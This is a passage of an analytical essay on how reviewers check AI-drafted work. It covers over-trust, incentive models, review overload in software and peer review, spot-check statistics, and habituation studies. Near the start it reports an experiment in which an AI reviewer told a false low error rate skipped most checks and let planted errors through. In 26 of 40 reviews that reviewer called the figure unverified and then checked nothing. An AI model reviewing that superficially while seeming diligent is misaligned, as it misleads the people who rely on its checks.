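Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers, with no human participants. The reviewer in every trial was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or two swapped digits. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine look-ups covered the whole brief. It was instructed to count each look-up as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

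In the main comparison, the reviewer checked the same 40 draft briefs under different instructions, and the true error rate was 30%. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer look-ups per brief than when told the truth, and made none on 29 of the 40. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was told the true rate. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

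The AI reviewer responded reasonably to the false rate, because 3% is below the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. It also corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the AI described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

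In a separate set of trials with varying error rates, the AI reviewer was told the true rate. It checked more when the rate was higher, as the theory predicts, but in 96% of these reviews it checked either every figure or none.

This is decent evidence that a false error rate can make an AI reviewer fast and careless. It is weak evidence about people, who are rarely given a written error rate and a price for each mistake. The results resemble those of an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 on a task it was unsuited to finished sooner and were wrong more often, although the consultants may have checked little because little was at stake. The AI experiment was also small, and Lijo prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude, so an independent replication would be valuable.

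### When someone else pays for the error

The reviewer in the model counts all 600 minutes of downstream work, whoever has to do it. Real reviewers often have less reason to count it all, because that work may fall on a client or a colleague. Suppose a reviewer counts only 60 of those minutes, perhaps the time they would spend apologising and issuing a correction themselves. Their threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 10%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, this reviewer stops checking and saves about 13 minutes of checking and repairs per draft, while other people spend about 49 more minutes dealing with the errors. Telling the reviewer the AI's true error rate would not change their decision, because they already know it.

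It is unclear how much weight people give to harm that falls on others. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey of chatbot users in which 52.2% said they verify AI information before passing it on, and 58.5% said they verify it to be sure for themselves that it is accurate.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a rule for this behaviour. A person who could solve a problem more accurately than the AI will still accept the AI's answer if the gain in accuracy is smaller than the effort required divided by that person's stakes, meaning the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong. If the effort counts as one point and the stakes total ten, the person will accept an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are.

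*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same conflict more fully. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In one example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer, and the employer counts 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.

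For a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors, suppose doing a task by hand takes 1.5 points of effort. Giving it to the AI unchecked saves that effort but loses the worker 1.4 points in expected success, a net gain of 0.1 points. The employer loses 2.6 points and gets back only 0.45. A similar worker for whom the task takes one point of effort does it by hand, because delegating would still lose 1.4 points. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 points, so this worker hands the task over and the success rate on the task drops from 75% to 70%.

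The switch in this example is sudden. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a tiny change in the worker's or the AI's ability can turn someone who does the work by hand into someone who approves AI output unchecked. Lijo's reviewer instead checks a little less each time the drafts improve, which would give a watchful manager some warning. The jump in the Huang model depends partly on an assumption about costs, and the transition is smoother if each further share of the work costs more to delegate than the last.

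The researchers also fitted their model to the records of one clinician reading 38 cases. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time and got 39.5% of cases entirely right, compared with 44.7% alone. The difference is only two cases, so the example shows how to apply the model but does little to confirm it.

Paying reviewers for accurate work becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) explain in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A reviewer's effort changes the result only when the AI has made an error. If errors become ten times rarer, a fixed bonus for each correct output gives the reviewer a tenth of the incentive to check, so the employer has to offer ten times as much to get the same effort. More elaborate schemes can slow this increase, but Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the amount needed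 grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

Their work extends a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing these costs might sensibly delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* reports a related argument by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues about how relying on AI can reduce human effort. These arguments stop mattering once the error rate is below *q*†, because paying people to keep checking then wastes the firm's money.

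A rational cut in effort doesn't always lead to worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites a model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt in which a person chooses between two options and spends effort to gather information. In that model, machine predictions never make the decisions worse. But choosing between two options is much simpler than reviewing a draft.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

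The constant escape rate in the table is Lijo's least reliable result. The finding that over-trust makes work faster and worse is much more reliable.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error, although real drafts can contain several. A draft with 45 claims that each have a 1% chance of being wrong contains 0.45 errors on average. If the errors are equally costly and equally hard to find, the formula still works with 0.45 in place of *q*, and gives about 20 minutes of checking. Using the 36% chance of at least one error gives about 19 minutes, so the assumption makes little difference here. It matters more when errors come in groups. An analyst who finds one figure from the wrong quarter should suspect the others, but the model's reviewer sets the checking time in advance and doesn't change it. If the reviewer stops at the first error, slightly more errors get through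 as the drafts improve, rising from 0.60% when the original error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

The search formula also implies that a reviewer will eventually find any error, and that each minute is equally likely to reveal a remaining error. Omissions don't fit this well, since rereading a brief won't reveal a lawsuit it leaves out. Checking nine figures against nine sources doesn't fit either, because the search ends, and in the AI experiment a full check left nothing to find. When Lijo tried two differently shaped detection curves, the escape rate was no longer constant, but in all 12 comparisons over-trusting reviewers still took no longer and let through at least as many errors.

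Errors may also become harder to find as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the flow of AI output that people must approve, cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and argues that highly accurate output can therefore be harder to verify. Suppose that κ in the model doubles from five to ten minutes when the error rate falls from 10% to 2%. The threshold then doubles to 1.7%, the best checking time falls to under two minutes, and twice as many errors get through as before the drafts improved. The doubling of κ is hypothetical, and Lijo's experiment has no data on this effect, but the example shows how better drafts could lead even a careful reviewer to approve more errors.

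Reviewers are also selective about what they check. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described reading through the results and looking something up "if something seems off". That approach misses errors that look plausible. In the experiment's trials that allowed between one and nine look-ups, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the planted errors that repeated another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

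*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether people direct their checking towards wrong answers. When the interface gave no indication of the AI's uncertainty, participants showed no significant difference in how they verified right and wrong answers. When it showed how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer, 51% reported searching the internet when the answer was wrong and 40% when it was right. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments had no such effect. A cue about the whole answer can therefore steer checking towards errors, which amounts to lowering κ, but about half of the participants who saw it still reported no search when the AI was wrong.

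Finally, Lijo's reviewer can give each draft as much time as it deserves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give the worker a fixed number of hours, so time spent on one project is taken from another. Suppose setting up a project takes as long as correcting an AI error does on average. Their equations then imply that a worker with a useless AI fails on 32% of projects, while a worker whose AI has just become good enough to leave unchecked fails on 50%. The second worker still completes over 50% more successful projects in the same hours, so tolerating more failures makes sense, but only because the model counts no loss from a failed project beyond the time already spent on it. In practice, a brief with a false revenue figure usually does further harm.

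Qi and Wang also find that over-trust does more damage than under-trust. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits as it improves, though more slowly, but one who overrates it enough can produce fewer successful projects as it gets better, sometimes fewer than they would without it.

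## When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

Most reviewers have limited hours and little control over how many drafts arrive. If the number of drafts doubles and the hours don't, each draft gets half the time, and more than twice as many errors get through.

The detection formula in Lijo's model gives an idea of how quickly this gets worse. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer has 240 minutes a day and divides them equally among the drafts. As before, 10% of drafts contain an error, which takes five minutes to find on average. Ignoring the time spent on repairs:

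| Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Errors caught per day | Errors that get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 91% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 6 | 70% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 3 | 45% | 3.6 | 4.4 |

When the number of drafts quadruples, the reviewer misses more than twenty times as many errors, because there are more errors to find and the reviewer finds a smaller share of them. The reviewer still catches twice as many errors per day as before, so a manager who counts corrections would think review had improved.

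This reviewer can properly handle at most about 20 drafts. Giving each of 40 drafts the 12.3 minutes recommended in the earlier example would take more than eight hours. Better drafts can make up the difference, but their error rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.5% for the reviewer with 40 drafts to miss no more errors than the reviewer with 20.

The table is also somewhat optimistic because it treats every minute as time spent finding errors. If opening a draft and working out what it is about takes two minutes, a reviewer with 80 drafts has one minute left for each, and about 6.5 errors get through.

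### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose output outgrew its reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limits on spending for commercial AI coding tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

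By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows (most figures are approximate):

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
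| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A silent human approval | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Volume had tripled, so humans still reviewed more changes than before. But the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. If the share was also 11% in early 2025, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of time for careful review and to approve the rest without it. However, some of those approvals may have followed a full reading, especially if an AI reviewer had already raised the point a human would have made.

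Waiting times support the idea that careful review had become scarce. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human review with comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting more work bypass careful human review, which never returned to its earlier speed.

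### Evidence that quality held up

Some of the study's other results are more reassuring. The company labels pull requests it attributes to AI, and these were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. These comparisons adjust for the author, the month and the size of the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He and colleagues, however, found no difference in rounds.

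So the company's reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI work less carefully than other work, but this can't show that review stayed as thorough as before. The comparison covers only pull requests from the same month, when the same overloaded reviewers handled both kinds. If they had halved the attention they gave to everything, AI-labelled work would still have looked no worse than the rest. The longer review time is also ambiguous because it includes any time a pull request spent waiting.

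The strongest evidence against a decline in quality is that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something, so the share should have risen if reviewers had started approving much more defective code.

But reverts capture only some defects, because someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. A mistake in a rarely used billing rule could go unnoticed for months, and by then so much other code might depend on the change that undoing it would be impractical. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted.

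Growth in output can also make the revert rate look better than it is. Reverts come after the changes they undo, so this month's reverts are divided by a number of pull requests that has since grown. The effect is probably modest here, because with volume tripling over roughly a year, a one-month delay would lower the rate by only about a tenth.

Many teams patch a defect instead of reverting it, so bug fixes are worth checking too. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to count and may inflate the estimate. In a separate test, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change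 than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. The test didn't count bugs that a colleague fixed.

The study is good evidence that quality didn't collapse. It can't show whether the reviews that disappeared had been catching many problems, whether automated reviewers successfully replaced them, or whether defects are building up unnoticed.

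### What automated review can replace

How much a company loses by moving review to AI depends on what the AI reviewers catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on old pull requests containing bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. The best system found 71.9% of the bugs in public projects within its five highest-ranked comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards.

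These figures probably overstate how well automated review worked at He and colleagues' company. The best system used Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026, after their study ended. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, found 47.7%. Performance was also up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes. But the systems were improving quickly.

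Even an imperfect automated reviewer may do better than a human with too little time. In the illustration with 80 drafts a day, the reviewer has three minutes per draft and misses 4.4 errors. An automated reviewer that catches 64% of the errors would miss about 2.9. If the human then also spent three minutes on each draft, about 1.6 would get through. This assumes the remaining errors are no harder for the human to find, which may be too hopeful, and the 64% catch rate is for software bugs and may not carry over to briefs or reports. Still, the illustration suggests that adding automated review is a good idea, but that replacing human review with it gives up much of the benefit.

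AI review doesn't seem to have made the workload manageable. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and analysed 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because people with long queues are more likely to try it. Most users still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster.

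In the survey, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they checked less thoroughly than they would like. Compared with the period before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often. But 71% said their reviews now focused more on broad questions such as design and intent. Some of the decline in written comments at other companies may therefore come from people leaving small faults to the AI, which would be sensible if the AI finds them.

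### Public software projects

Public projects show a similar decline in comments, even where humans still review most changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Humans still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, but by June 2026 their comments per line on those changes had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level. On changes with detected AI use, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level.

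These reviewers may not be commenting less in total. If someone writes the same number of comments while the amount of code doubles, the comments per line halve. The drop would also look worse if AI tools use more lines to do the same job. A team that tracks only whether each change had a reviewer would see that share hold steady at 80% and miss the drop.

For accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30% across all projects, or to about 40% in projects that remained active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume, whether or not there was evidence of AI use.

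Human review can be rarer still for pull requests written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them and found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% had reviews only from other agents, and 15.9% showed some human involvement. These figures don't establish that volume caused the lack of human review, since they aren't compared with the number of available reviewers. The owner of a small project can also read and merge a change without recording a review.

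### Academic peer review

Academic peer reviewers face a similar problem when submissions grow. Peer review is a useful comparison from outside software because conferences count both submissions and reviewers. It differs from checking an AI draft in that the reviewer judges someone else's paper and won't put their own name on it.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate that annual growth in submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards. It also describes a journal whose submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, adding to its editors' and reviewers' work. Much of the increase came from manuscripts that scored highly for AI assistance.

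The number of reviewers can grow along with output. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. The average of about 3.9 reviews per paper and 4.2 per reviewer suggests that papers were still being reviewed. The paper notes that these totals don't show that AI caused the growth in submissions, or that any particular reviewer had more to do.

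*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent decline over the years in the quality of the typical review at three major venues for AI research. The study measured how much each review contained, whether its suggestions were practical, and whether it referred to specific parts of the paper.

Those measures don't count the errors reviewers found, and they may not reflect human effort either. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were very likely AI-generated. A language model can easily write a long review full of specific suggestions and page references, so scores could stay steady during a shift from human to automated review like the one in He and colleagues' study.

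### From reading everything to spot checks

A reviewer who can't read every draft properly can skim them all or read only some. With the earlier numbers, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each of 40 drafts misses 1.2 errors. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each of 20 drafts and approves the rest unread misses about 2.2. Reading fewer drafts works better if the reviewer knows which ones are risky, or if skimming catches almost no errors.

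Spot checks are more useful for estimating the error rate than for removing errors. Suppose a firm produces 200 drafts a month and 3% contain an error, so about six are faulty. On average, a random sample of 20 will include 0.6 faulty drafts, and the other 5.4 will go out unchecked.

A spot check of 20 drafts isn't a very good test. If 3% of drafts contain errors, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and a firm that finds no errors may decide to check fewer drafts next month. But a clean sample of 20 is also compatible with an error rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Careless checking makes the drafts look better, because a reviewer who catches only half the errors in the sample has a 74% chance of finding none.

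Cutting the sample after every clean result makes the problem worse. Suppose the firm checks 20 drafts in the first month, ten in the second and five in the third, as long as it finds no errors. There is about a one in three chance that all three samples will be clean even if the error rate never changes. The firm could then be checking five drafts out of 200 and believe that its earlier results justified the smaller sample.

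Supporting that decision takes a much larger sample. By the calculation in Lijo's essay, a firm would need 99 randomly chosen drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 3% are faulty. For the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, it would need 352. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar calculation for audits of whether developers understand their AI-assisted work. If 5% of projects would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

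All of this assumes a random sample, which is hard to maintain when people are busy. Reviewers are tempted to pick short drafts, familiar subjects, or whatever is at the top of the queue. This tendency is inferred from the effort involved, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 150 of the firm's 200 drafts are short and have a 1% error rate, while the other 50 are long and have a 9% error rate. The overall rate is still 3%. If the reviewer picks 20 short drafts instead of 20 at random, the chance that the sample contains no errors rises from 54% to 82%. Checking more short drafts won't fix this, because even checking all 150 would give an error rate of about 1%.

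Choosing to review the drafts that seem risky is easier to defend, but the old signs of risk may no longer be reliable. Developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues used to decide how closely to review a change partly by the author's experience and past work. One said reviewers now had to give every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because even a good programmer might have submitted AI code without examining it.

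Some reviewers now use AI to help choose what to review. Among survey respondents who described how they used AI for review, 25% used it to decide which parts of a pull request to focus on and 13% to decide which pull requests to prioritise. This may lead reviewers to more errors than picking the shortest drafts would. But if the AI tends to miss a certain kind of error, it will also tend not to select drafts that contain it.

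## How repeated approval lowers scrutiny

Even a reviewer with enough time may check less after approving a long run of good drafts. Psychologists studied this problem long before generative AI, in people who read radar screens, X-rays and cockpit displays. They found that attention fades during a long session, that people overlook things that rarely appear, and that operators stop checking equipment that keeps working.

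### Attention during a long session

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began investigating why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). In his best-known task, people watched a clock hand for rare irregularities in its movement and noticed fewer of them over time. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the drop in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes sooner on harder tasks.

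People may catch fewer signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from everything else (lower *sensitivity*), or because they can still tell but now want stronger evidence before they report one (a stricter *criterion*). Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe how researchers began using signal detection theory in the early 1960s to separate these explanations. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) objects that much of the research still relies on the detection rate alone, which can't distinguish the two.

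A reviewer who starts catching fewer errors may have become more reluctant to query anything, or worse at telling right claims from wrong ones. The rate of mistaken queries helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a reviewer at first queries 80% of the wrong claims in a set of drafts and 10% of the right ones, but later queries only 60% of the wrong ones. If the reviewer has only become more reluctant, the standard version of signal detection theory predicts that mistaken queries will also fall, to about 3%. If the reviewer has become worse at spotting the difference, mistaken queries will stay near 10% or rise. A firm that plants errors in drafts should therefore also count how often reviewers query correct claims.

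Mackworth's results apply only loosely to documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A draft also stays available, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the paragraph. And a decline that sets in within half an hour probably can't explain a change over several months, because reviewers rest between workdays.

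### Errors that rarely appear

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. North American screening programmes find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether that rarity affects how well readers detect them. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common, according to the HealthManagement article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching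 for hazards.

The rarer a particular kind of target is, the more likely people are to miss it. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an analyst who corrects a wrong date every week but has never come across an invented court case may check dates carefully without checking whether the cases are real.

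The total number of misses can still fall as errors become rarer. At the miss rates in the 2005 experiment, people searching 1,000 images would miss about 35 tools if half the images contained one, and about three if 1% did. So when AI drafts improve, the rare-target effect offsets some of the gain in safety, but it would have to be far stronger than in that experiment to make the improved drafts less safe than the old ones.

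Some of the effect may be sensible. If missing an error does as much harm as querying a sound claim, and half of all claims are wrong, a reviewer should query a claim whenever the evidence favours an error, even slightly. If only 1% of claims are wrong, the evidence should favour an error by 99 to 1 before the reviewer queries the claim. But if a missed error also does 99 times as much harm as a needless query, the original standard applies again. Requiring stronger evidence before querying a claim is therefore reasonable for typing mistakes but dangerous for tumours or false revenue figures.

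Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Someone whose mind is wandering isn't applying any criterion, so it would be hard to call those misses sensible. Haste may also contribute, since people who can take back their last answer correct some of their own mistakes. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites earlier experiments in which neither forcing people to slow down nor having them search in pairs increased the number of rare targets they found.

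### A system that has worked so far

Complacency depends on what the reviewer believes about the AI. When the AI has a good record, reviewers have a reason to turn to their other work first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is consistent with this, as it found that complacency occurs when tasks compete for attention.

A weekend's rest relieves fatigue but doesn't erase the AI's good record, so complacency could explain why a reviewer checks less after six months than after one. Complacency is also the easiest of these effects to confuse with calibrated trust, because a good record should make a reviewer check less.

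### Seven months of code reviews

The study by Yu and colleagues of 400 people reviewing AI-written code offers a rare look at the same reviewers over several months. Its data come from projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that at least 100 users had starred. Each reviewer had completed ten or more reviews of changes written by AI agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Between a reviewer's earlier and later reviews, behaviour changed as follows:

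| | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median delay before the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |

The approval gap between the first and last tenths of reviews is about twice the gap between the halves, mostly because of averaging. When approval rises steadily, both halves include reviews near the midpoint, where approval rates are similar, and this narrows the gap between their averages. A steady rise of 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last would put the halves about eight points apart, so the two gaps reflect much the same trend. The gap between the tenths is noisier because half of the reviewers had 17 reviews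 or fewer, which leaves at most two in each tenth.

Yu and colleagues report that requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% both when comparing halves and when comparing tenths. The figure for the halves looks like a mistake. Averaging the tenths gives about 8.9% for the first half and 6.7% for the second, so the drop between halves was probably much smaller.

On GitHub, a reviewer can comment without approving or requesting changes, and more than half of these reviews did only that, so a 30% approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. The share of comment-only reviews fell from about 61% in the first tenth to 52% in the last, which accounts for more of the rise in approvals than the fall in requests for changes does.

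Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. The increase in approval was clear only for Copilot, where it was 9.1 points. For each of the other three agents, the result is compatible with no change.

Yu and colleagues checked whether these reviewers were becoming more lenient overall. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of AI-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had dropped to 29.1%, and the rate for AI-written changes was about ten percentage points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates. But agents may have taken over the easy jobs and left people with the difficult ones, which would lower approval of human work even if reviewers' standards hadn't changed.

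### Habituation or calibrated trust

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers approved more and commented less. They think reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would also approve more, but would inspect just as thoroughly.

In Lijo's model, a rational reviewer checks less as the drafts improve. Better drafts also get fewer comments, even from a reviewer who reads as closely as ever, because there is less to comment on.

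Quite a small improvement would be enough. The table below takes the model's earlier example, in which an error takes five minutes to find, and assumes that comments rise and fall with the number of errors found. Both columns produce the 22% fall in comments that the study reports:

| Illustration | Drafts improve | Drafts stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 10% → 8% | 10% → 10% |
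| Checking time per draft | 12.3 → 11.2 minutes | 12.3 → 6.3 minutes |
| Errors found per 100 drafts | 9.2 → 7.1 | 9.2 → 7.1 |
| Errors approved per 100 drafts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 2.9 |

The reviewer on the left is perfectly calibrated. The reviewer on the right leaves the same number of comments but has halved the checking time for no good reason and lets through more than three times as many errors.

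Yu and colleagues also emphasize that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Those whose rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. But reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they want corrected. If some reviewers' agents improved more than others', those reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they reviewed just as carefully.

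The study didn't measure how long reviewers spent inspecting changes, and the longer delay doesn't show it either. The delay runs from when an agent submits a change to when the reviewer responds, so 13.5 hours could include two minutes of reading or two hours. Busy reviewers could plausibly have left changes in the queue longer and spent less time inspecting them, but these data can't confirm that.

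A better argument for habituation is that approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If a new version of an agent had improved everyone's drafts at once, the date should have mattered more than it did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also get better drafts because they have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. The size of the typical change stayed flat, but that doesn't rule out better drafts, since a 50-line change can be good or bad.

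People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed rather than any one agent. But the developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and similar improvements across the agents would produce the same pattern.

Some habituation seems likely, given the older research on complacency. Without a measure of code quality, we can't tell how much of the rise habituation explains.

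An audit could supply one. GitHub usually keeps the original version of a change, so independent programmers could take a random sample from each reviewer's early and late periods and count the errors before and after review, without knowing which period each change came from. They would need roughly 700 approved changes from each period to distinguish between the two columns of the table, and the 11,429 reviews include about 3,800 approvals. Planting errors would give a more direct answer, but only for future reviews.

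### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

An experiment can fix the quality of the AI in advance, which removes the main uncertainty in the code study. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew every applicant's real score. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI tools, and the instructions told them how accurate their tool was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the results come from the other 32:

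| AI tool | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 19 | 85% |

(The figures are approximate and adjust for differences between the recruiters.)

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 85% tool spent about ten seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool, but about as long as those with no AI. The weaker tool may therefore have made people work harder, although people often cite the experiment as proof that good AI makes workers lazy. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

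The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in accuracy, 75% versus 74%, could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to. He also notes that the instructions praised the better tool more warmly, so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the tool's accuracy did.

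Collins's main objection is that the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters who used it overruled it often enough to lower accuracy to 74%, so on this task they would have done better to rubber-stamp its output.

In Dell'Acqua's theory, by contrast, people check only when the effort is worthwhile. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking a recommendation, and the effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a right decision. If there is a 15% chance that the recommendation is wrong, checking is worthwhile, and the final decision is always right. If a more accurate AI cuts that chance to 5%, checking takes more effort than it is worth, so the recruiter accepts the recommendation and is wrong 5% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter knows the odds and acts sensibly.

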